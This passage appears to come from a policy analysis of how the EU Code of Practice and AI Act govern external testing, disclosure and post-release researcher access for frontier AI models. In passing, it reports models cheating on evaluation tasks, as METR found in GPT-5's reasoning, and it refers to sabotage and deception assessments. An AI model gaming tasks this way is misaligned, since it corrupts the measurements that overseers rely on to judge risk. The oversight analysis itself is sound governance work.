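Under the Code, a Signatory can submit its full Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the Signatory to be acting in good faith. It must still provide an interim report without delay, with its detailed reasons for accepting the risk and an account of whether and how external evaluators influenced the decision. It must also finish the full risk assessment before release. The extension might therefore free a few days of writing time for testing, but it doesn't let the developer release the model before the outside evaluation is finished.

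If a developer opens its call for evaluators only 25 business days before release and finds a good one, it can't claim the exemption for a failed search. It can offer the evaluator at most five of those days, so it must either delay the release or defend five days as adequate.

### What 500 test runs would need

Point (4) requires adequate computing budgets, "including to allow for sufficiently long model evaluation runs, parallel execution, and re-runs". For example, an evaluator who runs 100 long agent tasks five times each needs enough computing resources for 500 runs. Five attempts per task is plausible because Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that Anthropic has reported five-attempt results for some weapons-related tests. With five attempts, a model that solves a task one time in ten has a 41% chance of solving it at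 least once.

The estimate is based on runs that each last 10 hours and process 10 million tokens, at an average price of $4 per million tokens. The token count is high mostly because the model keeps rereading its earlier work. These figures are illustrative, and real ones vary widely.

| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Runs | 500 |
| Tokens | 5 billion |
| Computing cost | $20,000 |
| Time with 50 runs at once | 100 hours, or just over 4 days |
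| Time with 10 runs at once | 500 hours, or about 3 weeks |

An evaluator limited to ten runs at once needs most of the four-week window for a single pass, so a bug discovered at the end would ruin the evaluation. Fifty runs at once would leave time to fix the bug and start again. A developer could therefore provide all the tokens an evaluator asked for and still make the test impractical by limiting how fast the evaluator could use them.

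Stronger elicitation costs much more. METR's template calls for running agents until their performance levels off or the computing costs as much as paying a skilled person to do the task. If each task would take a person eight hours at $100 an hour, the limit is $800 a run, or $400,000 for 500 runs. At the same speed, a run that reached the limit would last 200 hours, and the evaluator would have to do all 500 at once to finish in just over eight days. Performance in many runs would level off well before that, but the evaluator can't know which in advance.

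These sums are small for a frontier developer but large for a non-profit. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations but uses tokens that developers provide, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. A Signatory may rely on an evaluator's own assurance that it has enough staff. The Signatory must also provide adequate engineering budgets and support, including for finding software bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is.

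### Is 20 days enough for each check?

Evaluators usually have enough time for document review. On 12 March, METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's report covered far more than a capability score. METR examined two versions of it, dated 29 and nine days before the review was published.

Evaluators can probably also re-analyze records in the time available, if they have complete logs on the first day. At half an hour per transcript, three people could read 500 transcripts in about ten working days, and software can do a first pass. METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning and found many cases of cheating. Deciding how to treat such cases can take longer than finding them. METR measures a model by its time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. For GPT-5.6 Sol,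 METR got about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

Reproduction is probably feasible in 20 days if the developer supplies working code as well as its tasks. Based on the figures above, an evaluator could spend a week installing everything, a week running it and two weeks on problems and analysis. This estimate rests on little experience. After OpenAI shared some internal results on GPT-4.5 in 2025, METR called verifying developers' own results "a promising direction to explore further".

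Evaluators have time for a new test only if most of it already exists. In reports quoted by miclchen, METR said its evaluation of GPT-5 took three weeks using its established approach, and described its work on o3 as taking "only three weeks". Charnock and colleagues conclude that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious vulnerabilities, and usually can't design new methods or rerun failed tests. They expect experimental white-box methods to need more than 20 business days.

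Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected that developing the necessary experiments would take "a significant amount of time", according to the system card that miclchen quotes. Writing up the results can take longer than the assessment itself. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a much broader study of AI agents inside four companies, had a four-week assessment window, and METR published it nine weeks after the window closed.

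## What the EU Code makes developers disclose

After testing, the EU Code requires a Signatory to report to the AI Office on its scores, its transcripts and any findings from an outside evaluator, which it will usually have. The AI Office must keep the report confidential under Article 78 of the AI Act. The external evaluator receives only what it needs for its own tests, and the public may receive a summary. The table shows what the AI Office, the evaluator and the public can each expect under the European Commission's text.

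| | AI Office | External evaluator | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's results | All relevant results | Past results, where appropriate | A high-level description of the risk assessment results, where necessary |
| How the developer ran and scored its tests | A description | Nothing specified | Nothing specified |
| Developer's tasks | A description | Test sets, where appropriate | Nothing specified |
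| Transcripts | At least five random samples per evaluation, and more on request | Those from its own tests | Nothing specified |
| Evaluator's report | Any available report, within the limits of confidentiality | Its own | Only if the evaluator or developer publishes it |
| Permitted redactions | Those that national security law requires | Whatever the contract allows | Details that could weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |
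| Deadline | Release, or up to 15 business days later | In time for its tests | None |

### The report to the AI Office

Under Measure 7.3, point (1)(e), the Model Report must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. The Signatory must describe the tasks, how it ran and scored them, and how it elicited the model's abilities. It must also compare the scores with human performance where applicable, and across model versions and test settings.

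The word "all" makes it harder for developers to report only a convenient figure. If a developer's model solves 34 of 100 hacking tasks without a debugger and 47 with one, the developer must report both scores. On its website, it might mention only the 34, which looks much safer if the threshold is 50. A Signatory that left a run out of its report would be breaking its commitment, though officials would have trouble discovering the omission.

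The description of the scoring is less useful, because it won't reveal whether the scoring code marks correct answers as wrong. The Model Report doesn't have to include that code, although a Signatory may send it to the AI Office as one way of showing that an evaluation is reproducible.

Point (g) requires the Signatory to describe the access and resources that internal and external testers received. The Signatory can instead arrange for external evaluators to describe theirs directly to the AI Office. Officials should prefer this, because a developer might report three weeks of access without mentioning that the model changed in the second week. But the Signatory decides whether to use this option, which covers only access and resources, not the evaluators' findings.

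Measure 7.4 requires a Signatory to attach or link to any available reports from its external evaluators, and to explain why it chose those evaluators or why it had none. Attaching a report doesn't imply endorsement, so a Signatory must include even reports it disagrees with.

Developers must attach evaluators' reports only as far as doing so respects existing confidentiality obligations and lets evaluators keep control over publication. A developer's own non-disclosure agreement would be a weak reason to withhold a critical report, because the agreement protects the developer's secrets, which the developer is free to share with the AI Office. The exception makes more sense as protection for the evaluator's private test questions or a government institute's classified material.

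The word "available" leaves a larger gap. If an evaluator gives its findings by phone, there is no report to attach. The Signatory would still have to explain, under Measure 7.2, whether and how the evaluator's input influenced the decision to release the model, but officials would have only the Signatory's account of those findings.

### What five transcripts can show

Under Measure 7.3, point (1)(f), the Signatory must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, to help officials interpret the results independently. It must also include any transcripts that materially affect the understanding of a risk. If the AI Office asks for more, the Signatory must provide "a sufficiently large number" of random samples.

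If a scoring fault affects 10% of a large set of transcripts, the chance that five randomly chosen transcripts are all scored correctly is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%. A sample of five would therefore include at least one error about 41% of the time. Officials would need 29 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one.

| Share of transcripts wrongly scored | Chance that five samples include an error | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
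|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 299 |
| 5% | 23% | 59 |
| 10% | 41% | 29 |
| 25% | 76% | 11 |

Five correctly scored transcripts are therefore weak evidence that the scoring works. Even if 45% of all transcripts were scored incorrectly, a random sample of five would contain no scoring errors about one time in 20.

In the example of a developer that reports 34 out of 100 against a threshold of 50, the model would have reached the threshold if the scorer had wrongly failed 16 correct solutions. A random sample of five transcripts would miss all 16 errors 41% of the time. Officials could raise their chance of seeing at least one error from 59% to 76% by asking for samples only from the 66 failures, where all the wrongly failed solutions would be.

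These figures hold only if officials recognise an error when they see it. The Code mentions inputs and outputs but not the score each transcript received. Without the score, an official might read a correct solution and not know that the grading code had marked it wrong. A Signatory would defeat the purpose of the samples by leaving out the scores, but officials might have to ask for them.

The Signatory also draws the samples itself, so it could draw several sets of five and send the least alarming one, which would no longer be random. The AI Office could prevent this by asking for a numbered list of all the transcripts and choosing the numbers itself. It would also need to settle what counts as one evaluation. If a Signatory has 100 hacking tasks covering five subjects, such as web servers and passwords, it could count them as one evaluation and send five transcripts, or as five evaluations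 and send 25.

With the first five transcripts, an official can spot-check the records but can't fully re-analyze them. An official who finds one error knows that something is wrong but can't tell whether the true score is 36 or 60. Someone has to review all 66 failures to correct the score. The Code also calls for enough samples to interpret the result, though a developer might object that 66 out of 66 is not a "sample". Separately, the Commission has had the power to request information since August 2026.

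### Late reports and old records

Under Measure 7.7, Signatories must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, with only the redactions that national security law requires. A Signatory can therefore deliver the report on the day of release, so officials may not have read it when customers start using the model.

If the AI Office allows the Signatory 15 extra business days, officials have only the interim report in the meantime. That report gives the reasons for accepting the risk and any important changes in the wider risk landscape. It doesn't have to include the evaluation results, the samples or the outside evaluators' reports. For the first three weeks after release, officials might therefore know why the developer considers the model safe without being able to check any of the evidence. Updated reports are due within five business days of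 the company's final approval. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail throughout.

Measure 10.1 requires Signatories to keep a detailed description of their evaluations, including the results, for at least ten years after release, and to give it to the AI Office on request. It doesn't expressly require them to keep the transcripts or the scoring code. However, they must supply more samples if the AI Office asks, which implies that they must keep transcripts for some time. The safest reading is that they should keep them as long as the description. Without the transcripts, later re-analysis is impossible. Reproducing the result would also require the old model and its test environment, which the measure doesn't mention either.

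### Who controls the evaluator's findings

The Code doesn't entitle external evaluators to see the Model Report, so they may never learn how the developer described their work to the AI Office or whether it left out a caveat. Some developers share more by choice. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) discusses Anthropic's planned redactions for the public version.

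Whether an evaluator can publish its findings about an unreleased model depends mainly on its contract. The Code's definition of independence protects evaluators from the Signatory's control in reaching conclusions, but does not guarantee that they can publish them. Measure 7.4 refers to evaluators keeping control over publication, which suggests that the drafters expected them to have it. However, this reference only limits what the Signatory must attach to its report. The Code limits publication delays for evaluators who test a model after release, but has no equivalent rule for evaluations before release.

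Developers' policies on publishing outside evaluators' findings varied in late 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). Anthropic and xAI let evaluators publish after a company review and possible redaction. OpenAI had to approve work done under a non-disclosure agreement before its release, and had the final say over what went into its system card (its public report on the model's tests). Google DeepMind collected the evaluators' analyses and raw data, had its own experts rate the severity of any harm, and wrote the reports internally. It disclosed that outsiders had tested the model but did not name them, so readers could not ask them whether the summary was fair.

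METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under such an agreement in June 2026. By METR's account, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about the evaluation, as they had for its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max the previous November. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR had an informal understanding that the review was only meant to catch confidential material. METR changed none of its conclusions because of the review, but still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

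Redactions can make a finding harder to check even when they don't change the conclusion. Sato, a METR staff member, listed what METR had removed from its public report on GPT-5: details of OpenAI's written assurances, some background on an interim report, and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. Sato said none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone. But an outsider would need extracts like those from the model's reasoning to re-analyse the records.

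METR had more freedom in its study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. The companies could redact non-public information about themselves but had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy. But METR disclosed some important limits on this independence. Any company could have left the study without public notice before approving the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether another company took part and withdrew. METR also set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions, and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

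*Frontier AI Auditing* explains that evaluators depend on good relations with developers for access to the next model, so they may avoid findings or disclosures that could put that access at risk, even if developers have no veto. METR says the need to maintain these relationships affected its decisions.

Reviewers who see confidential material can still publish criticism. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research and development. Anthropic had shared non-public material for the review, and METR concluded that the company's report did not adequately support that claim. Anthropic deserves credit for cooperating with a review that could go against it, but another developer could choose a reviewer it expected to be kinder, or insist on a veto.

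*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes contract terms that would deal with much of this. The developer would see the evaluator's report before publication and could redact narrowly defined sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction was material to its conclusions. The paper also mentions exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before publication, to reassure nervous companies. These would undo most of the benefit, because a developer could withdraw whenever the results were bad. Withdrawing would be less effective for a Signatory, which would still have to give the AI Office any report the evaluator had finished.

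### What the public receives

Measure 10.2 requires a Signatory to publish a summarised version of its Model Report "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The Signatory may remove material to protect its safeguards and sensitive commercial information. It does not need to publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer.

The Code doesn't specify who decides what is necessary, so the Signatory decides first. It should still expect to publish something for a new flagship model. The measure would have almost no purpose if a Signatory could argue that publication is never necessary because the AI Office already has the full report. The Code's recitals also recognise the importance of working with civil society, academia and companies that build on the model, and these groups can't help assess risks they know nothing about.

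The developer may not have to publish much. The summary must include "high-level descriptions of the systemic risk assessment results" and of the safeguards. It could say it had assessed the risk of cyberattacks as moderate and acceptable, without giving the score of 34, the number of tasks or the threshold. The developer wouldn't have to say whether an outsider had tested the model, though California requires this. The measure also sets no deadline, so the summary could appear weeks after release.

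Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that five members of the European Parliament objected to the final text in July 2025. They alleged that the Commission had allowed public transparency provisions to be removed at the last minute. They also complained that Parliament had not been consulted on the changes, while most AI providers had reportedly seen the full final draft. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, complained that the Code was still too prescriptive.

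Most large developers already publish more than Measure 10.2 requires. Anthropic, for example, promises in its framework to publish summaries of its capability and safeguards reports. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the framework 90% for sharing results with the public, governments and the company's own oversight bodies, but only 50% for third-party replication, because the framework didn't require anyone to replicate the results. Readers of a company's summaries may therefore have no way to check the scores in them.

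### Should the full report stay confidential?

The best reason to keep some details secret is that they would help an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* warns that reports on biological tests can draw attention to ways of misusing AI. If a developer published the prompts and tools that doubled its model's score on virology problems, an attacker could copy them.

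Confidentiality may also encourage candour, because a developer can tell officials about an embarrassing failure without telling its competitors. Developers may also have legal worries. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites Capital One, which a US court ordered to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. If outside scrutiny is voluntary, companies that invite it take on risks that others avoid, so fewer may invite it.

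The main argument against relying on confidential reports is that officials may miss problems that a larger group of readers would catch. Liu and Carlini, for example, found grading faults in public benchmarks without having to persuade a developer or regulator to investigate. AI Office staff would have to find similar faults themselves, starting from five transcripts per evaluation, and the Code would not require them to tell the public about any they found.

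McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests, and the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Both companies worked in regulated industries, so filing evidence with an authority didn't prevent the deception. Both concealed information deliberately, whereas a misleading AI score may well be an honest mistake, but public scrutiny can help with both problems.

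The case for secrecy is strong for pathogen details, working attack methods and private test questions. It is much weaker for the number of tasks, the number of attempts, the time limit and the exact model version. Publishing those would help a hacker very little, but could let a careful reader see that the developer had tested its model badly.

The Frontier Model Forum's paper also reports that some experts think developers should disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. This makes sense, because the details of a test are less hazardous if the model really failed it. These are also the claims outsiders most need to check, since a developer may rely on them to release a model with ordinary safeguards.

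### Proposals for fuller public reporting

The STREAM standard, which McCaslin and colleagues developed with 23 experts from government, companies and elsewhere, goes well beyond the public summary in Measure 10.2. They say it would be fairly easy to extend from chemistry and biology to cyberattacks. In addition to the details of the model version, scoring and elicitation described earlier, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to publish:

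- the results that would show that a model has, or lacks, a worrying ability
- an example of a test item and the model's response
- how uncertain the scores are, and how people perform on the same test
- what evidence would prove the developer's conclusion wrong
- how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements among them

Developers already give some of this information to the AI Office. Measure 7.2, for instance, requires a Signatory to describe the foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting the risk would no longer hold. Publishing that description would take the developer little extra work. Measure 7.3 doesn't ask how much time staff had for interpretation, so that information would be new to officials as well.

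The Frontier Model Forum proposes three tiers of disclosure for biological tests. The public would get the general methods, key findings, limitations and, where safe, sample tasks. Trusted experts and government agencies would also get detailed methods and threat models. Training data, private test sets and specific weaknesses in a model would normally stay with the developer and the few others who need them.

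The two proposals differ most on elicitation. McCaslin and colleagues want public reports to describe it in sufficient detail, while the Frontier Model Forum would generally share the details only with trusted experts. Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted the details made public, but they did not reach a consensus. As a compromise, its paper suggests publishing the hours spent on elicitation or the general kinds of tools used. This could alert readers to a low score caused by weak elicitation, without helping anyone break into a computer.

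When a detail is too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend showing it to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and including that party's statement in the public report. METR's review of Anthropic's redactions worked similarly. Since a Signatory usually has to appoint an external evaluator anyway, it could ask that evaluator to review the detail and provide the statement. The statement would be worth much more if the evaluator had read all 100 transcripts and not only the developer's description of them.

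## Access for independent researchers after release

Under Measure 3.5 of the EU Code, outsiders can also test a model once it is on the market. To help monitor it, a Signatory must give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators "adequate free access". For each systemic risk, the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the Code, lists what they should get:

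- the most capable version on the market for that risk
- that version's chains of thought, if available
- the matching version with the fewest safety mitigations (such as a helpful-only version, if one exists), with its chains of thought where available

The duty doesn't apply to a risk for which the model counts as similarly safe or safer. Access for evaluators is a firm commitment under the measure, which also lists 11 ways to monitor a model, including user feedback, bug bounties and public leaderboards, but only as examples to take into account.

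### What researchers get

The Code doesn't say how many evaluators are adequate. The plural "evaluators" suggests that one isn't enough, and two who both specialize in hacking would leave pathogens and manipulation unexamined. The number can differ for each item on the list, so a developer could let 40 researchers use the released version and only three use the helpful-only version.

"Free" almost certainly means free of charge. It can't mean unrestricted, because the measure calls for developers to apply security measures. The developer therefore pays for the computing, which could cost about $20,000 for a test with 500 long runs. A researcher given $500 of credits would have free access, but it would hardly be adequate.

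The most capable version can be hard to identify. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) describes the company's work to equip European cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and private companies with its most advanced cyber models. A developer that supplies such a model commercially in the EU has probably put it on the market, even if ordinary customers can't buy it. Evaluators studying cyber offence should then get that model rather than the weaker public one. The clause doesn't cover a model that the developer uses only internally.

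Developers can provide access through an API, on their premises, on hardware they supply or by publishing the weights, "as appropriate". The measure doesn't mention fine-tuning, logits, activations or gradients. A researcher could argue that access without fine-tuning isn't adequate, but would have less text to rely on than an evaluator testing the model before release. If the developer publishes the weights, researchers can fine-tune the model and see its logits, activations and gradients. However, a developer that published only the version with safeguards would still have to give evaluators its helpful-only version, if it had one.

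### Who can apply

Signatories must publish "suitable criteria for assessing applications", so a developer can't just invite a few researchers it already knows. Individuals can apply as well as organisations, because the European Commission's glossary defines an independent external evaluator as "a natural or legal person".

The Signatory writes the criteria for applicants. It could reasonably ask for experience in testing models, a research plan and secure storage for dangerous outputs. It could also exclude competitors' employees, who might otherwise qualify because they don't depend on the Signatory. A rule against applicants who had criticised the Signatory would not be suitable, because it would screen out the people most likely to find a problem. Requiring a doctorate is more debatable, since it might make sense for work on pathogens but would exclude many of the best hackers.

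The Code sets no deadline for answering applications and doesn't require the developer to explain a refusal or hear an appeal. With published criteria, a rejected applicant or the AI Office can at least ask which one the applicant failed to meet.

### How developers may use the results

Before release, a developer needs the evaluator's permission to store or analyse inputs and outputs from a test. After release, the developer may access, store and analyse evaluation results without permission, but only to assess and reduce systemic risk from the model. It still needs express permission to train its models on the inputs or outputs.

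This lets a developer fix a dangerous flaw quickly, but it protects a private test set less. Suppose a researcher runs 100 unpublished hacking tasks and the developer's safety team reads them. The team can't use them to train its next flagship model, but it may be able to use them to train a small filter that blocks similar requests, because the glossary defines "model" as a general-purpose model with systemic risk, and a filter isn't one. If the public version then did worse on those tasks, a researcher could check whether the filter was the cause by running the tasks on the version with the fewest mitigations, which the filter shouldn't affect.

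### Protection from retaliation

Signatories promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against evaluators for their testing or for publishing what they find. Suing a researcher would be legal retaliation, and closing or slowing down their account would be technical retaliation. The promise has five conditions, illustrated here with invented examples.

| The evaluator must not | Still protected | Probably not protected |
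|---|---|---|
| Intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless expressly permitted | A large test crashes the service by accident | The evaluator floods the service to see if it fails |
| Intentionally access, change or use sensitive or confidential user data in breach of EU law | The model reveals a customer's file, and the evaluator keeps only what is necessary, shows nobody and deletes it as soon as the law allows | The evaluator then goes looking for more files |
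| Intentionally use the access for activities that pose a significant risk to public safety and security | The model attacks machines on an isolated network | The model attacks a hospital |
| Use findings to threaten the developer, its users or others in the value chain | The evaluator gives a publication date under an agreed disclosure policy | The evaluator demands €50,000 to keep quiet |
| Depart from the developer's public procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities | The evaluator reports a flaw and waits as the procedure requires | The evaluator posts a working attack the same day |

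The first three conditions depend on intention, so an accident doesn't remove the protection. Automated enforcement is a harder case. A developer's misuse detector might suspend a researcher's account for sending hundreds of hacking prompts, even though the developer approved that work. If staff restore the account within a day, few people would call that retaliation, but if they leave it closed after learning who owns it, the developer has probably broken its promise.

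The promise covers "the independent external evaluators", which most naturally means those the developer has admitted under this measure. So someone who tests the model through an ordinary paid account probably can't rely on it. The promise also doesn't bind prosecutors, or a third party whose computers the researcher damaged.

It also doesn't clearly stop a developer from rejecting a critic's application to test its next model. So researchers still have reason to fear losing future access, as *Frontier AI Auditing* describes, though this fear should be weaker for a university group than for a company that depends on evaluation contracts for income.

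### The limit on delaying publication

A developer's disclosure procedure must say that the developer can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings. If a researcher sends the developer a paper on Monday 11 January 2027, the limit expires on Monday 22 February, ignoring public holidays. A developer can promise a shorter wait. A researcher can also send the findings before the paper is finished, so that the period starts earlier.

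The developer therefore has six weeks to check the work, fix what it can and prepare a reply, but it has no veto like the one a contract can give it before release.

A longer delay is allowed only if it is "exceptionally necessary", for example because disclosure would materially increase the systemic risk. A prompt that reliably gets nerve-agent instructions out of the public model could justify a longer delay, at least until the developer has blocked it, but a report that the model solved 58 of 100 hacking tasks almost never could. When a paper contains both, it makes sense to withhold the prompt and publish the score.

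The Code sets no upper limit on an exceptional delay in publication, and the developer first decides whether one is necessary. A researcher who publishes anyway risks losing the protection against retaliation if the AI Office later agrees with the developer.

### Does access after release make reproduction easier?

In some ways, researchers are better placed after release than evaluators are before it.

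| | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | May change before customers get it | The most capable released version, and its counterpart with the fewest mitigations |
| Time | 20 business days given as an example | No minimum, but monitoring continues until the developer retires the model |
| Developer's test sets and past results | Where appropriate | Not mentioned |
| Developer's scoring code | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
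| Publication | Depends on the contract | Delay of up to 30 business days, with exceptions |
| Influence on release | Can inform the decision | Can only lead to changes, restrictions or withdrawal |

For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside assessors early checkpoints, and the longest continuous access any of them had before release was two to three weeks, according to the Future of Life Institute. A researcher who starts after release can test the version customers use, and still has time to continue after discovering a bug in the third week.

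Developers update models after launch, and the clause in Measure 3.5 covers the most capable version on the market. That may be a different version by the time a second group tries to repeat the first group's work. The measure doesn't require developers to keep the old version running, so it doesn't guarantee the stable access that Charnock and colleagues recommend.

Researchers' lack of access to the developer's test tasks is a bigger obstacle. Appendix 3.4 entitles evaluators in the full risk assessment to test sets and past results where appropriate, but it doesn't cover researchers who apply under Measure 3.5. If a model scored 58 on a researcher's own hacking tasks and the developer had reported 34, the researcher couldn't show that the developer's score was wrong, because the developer could reply that the researcher's tasks were easier.

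Independent researchers can reproduce a developer's result when the developer used a public benchmark and fully described its prompts, tools and scoring. They would still have to check whether the developer had altered the questions, as OpenAI did with ProtocolQA for o3. For private tests, developers could let the evaluator who received the tasks before release keep them, then give that evaluator access under Measure 3.5 to rerun them on the released version. The evaluator would already have passed the security checks, and the rerun would show whether late training had changed the score.

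Researchers with the same access can also rerun another group's published tasks and code, and find a broken scorer or a lucky run. Reruns wouldn't confirm the developer's score of 34, but scores near 58 from several independent groups would be hard to dismiss.

These findings arrive late. If the developer takes 20 business days to approve an application, testing and writing take 40, and the developer then uses its full 30 business days, the developer learns the result 12 weeks after release and the public reads it after 18 weeks at the earliest. If the result shows that the risk is no longer acceptable, the developer must act, if necessary by restricting or withdrawing the model, but it can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

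The duty to attach evaluators' reports to the Model Report doesn't cover reports by researchers who get access after release, so the AI Office may have to find their work itself.

Measure 3.5 is therefore better suited to new tests than to reproducing a developer's earlier ones. It may also be outsiders' best opportunity to test for harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* calls the company's approach to this risk exploratory and suggests that monitoring after release may deal with it better than testing beforehand. If a developer does little testing for manipulation before release, outsiders have little to reproduce, and new tests on the released model become more important.

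### Which developers have opened programmes?

As of December 2026, web searches had found no selection criteria or access programmes under Measure 3.5 at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The searches didn't cover Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI, xAI or news reports, so one of those four companies may have a programme. OpenAI, Anthropic or Google may also have one under another name. There are probably few programmes, because the chairs who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties.

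The most relevant published material is the May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of its framework under the Code. It says the company "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", including independent evaluators, and describes monitoring after release by classifiers, human reviewers and investigators. It doesn't offer researchers access to released models, set criteria for selecting them, promise not to retaliate against them or limit delays to publication.

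OpenAI may have a programme that the summary leaves out. But in its template for developers, METR interprets the Code as requiring the full framework to describe how a company will meet Commitments 2 to 6, which include Measure 3.5. The template's summary covers evaluators' access in one sentence, so lack of space is a poor reason to omit the subject.

OpenAI's other programmes have different purposes. Its Red Teaming Network brings outside experts into model testing, and Trusted Access for Cyber helps legitimate defenders use its models. *Early access for safety testing*, an OpenAI invitation that predates the Code, let safety researchers apply to test models before release. OpenAI's help page on the AI Act has a contact form for customer support and copyright complaints and a separate route for reporting security incidents, but no route for researchers seeking access to a model.

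Less information is available about the other two companies. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that it would use its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". The announcement covers risk tiers, protection of weights and safety incidents. It doesn't mention access for outside researchers, but it is short and may have left the subject out. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* provides for involving external parties "where required or appropriate". The Code's Measure 3.5 requires this for a new flagship model, but researchers can't learn from the framework's phrase how to apply.

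A company might be giving researchers access privately, which could produce useful tests but wouldn't satisfy Measure 3.5. The measure requires published criteria so that people the company doesn't know can apply. A researcher who can't find any criteria can write to the company and cite the measure, or complain to the AI Office, but the Code doesn't entitle the researcher to an answer.

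## What public authorities may test for themselves

A researcher who wants to test a model has to apply to its developer for access, but since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to order access. The Commission acts through the AI Office, and its powers cover every provider of a general-purpose model on the European market, including companies such as Meta that did not sign the Code.

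### What the AI Act allows

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request the documents that providers must keep, along with any other information it needs to judge whether they are complying. A provider that doesn't respond, or that sends incomplete or misleading information, can be fined, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, and Article 93 lets the Commission require changes. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model "in extreme cases".

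Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about that risk. Oddly, Article 93 sets no such condition for a recall, though a court would probably expect good evidence before upholding one.

Under the Act, a provider that refuses access to its model for testing faces the same maximum fine as one that breaches the safety duties in Article 55.

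### When an evaluation can start

The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, but doesn't need its consent. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can then evaluate a model for either of two purposes:

- to assess the provider's compliance, "where the information gathered pursuant to Article 91 is insufficient"
- "to investigate systemic risks at Union level", "in particular following a qualified alert from the scientific panel"

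The first ground requires officials to ask for information before they ask for the model. The second has no such requirement but applies only to models with systemic risk. The words "in particular" make an alert only one possible reason to investigate under the second ground, although Lawfare describes the ground as if it depended on one.

The Commission appointed the scientific panel's 60 independent experts in June 2026. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, Article 90 allows it to alert the AI Office. An alert must set out the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. It also needs a simple majority, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

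In the example, the developer's reported score of 34 out of 100 on hacking tasks, against a threshold of 50, would alone give the panel little reason for an alert, but a score of 58 from an independent laboratory might give it one. The AI Office could also hear about the problem from someone involved. It has opened a secure reporting tool for people who work with model providers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). An external evaluator whose contract barred it from publishing the score of 58 could perhaps report it there.

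A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for refusing. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting access. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical discussions with providers "a first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where these discussions fall short.

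Amendments to the Act in 2026, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). They don't appear to have changed the power to evaluate models under Article 92, since the Commission's current text of the Act labels amended passages and nothing in that article is labeled.

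### How much access the Commission can demand

Article 92 mentions access through APIs "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, is much more specific. The Commission can ask for:

- the model's weights and source code
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
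- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while using the model
- "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", or more

The access must suit the aims of the evaluation, but the Commission decides what to request. An external evaluator working under the Code has to persuade the developer that the evaluation needs access to activations or fine-tuning, whereas the Commission could order the developer to give both to an expert it appoints.

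The Regulation also addresses some practical problems that outside evaluators face. The Commission can set a minimum speed and capacity for its access, so a developer can't technically comply while allowing only ten runs at once. It can also require the developer to switch off logging to protect the Commission's test questions.

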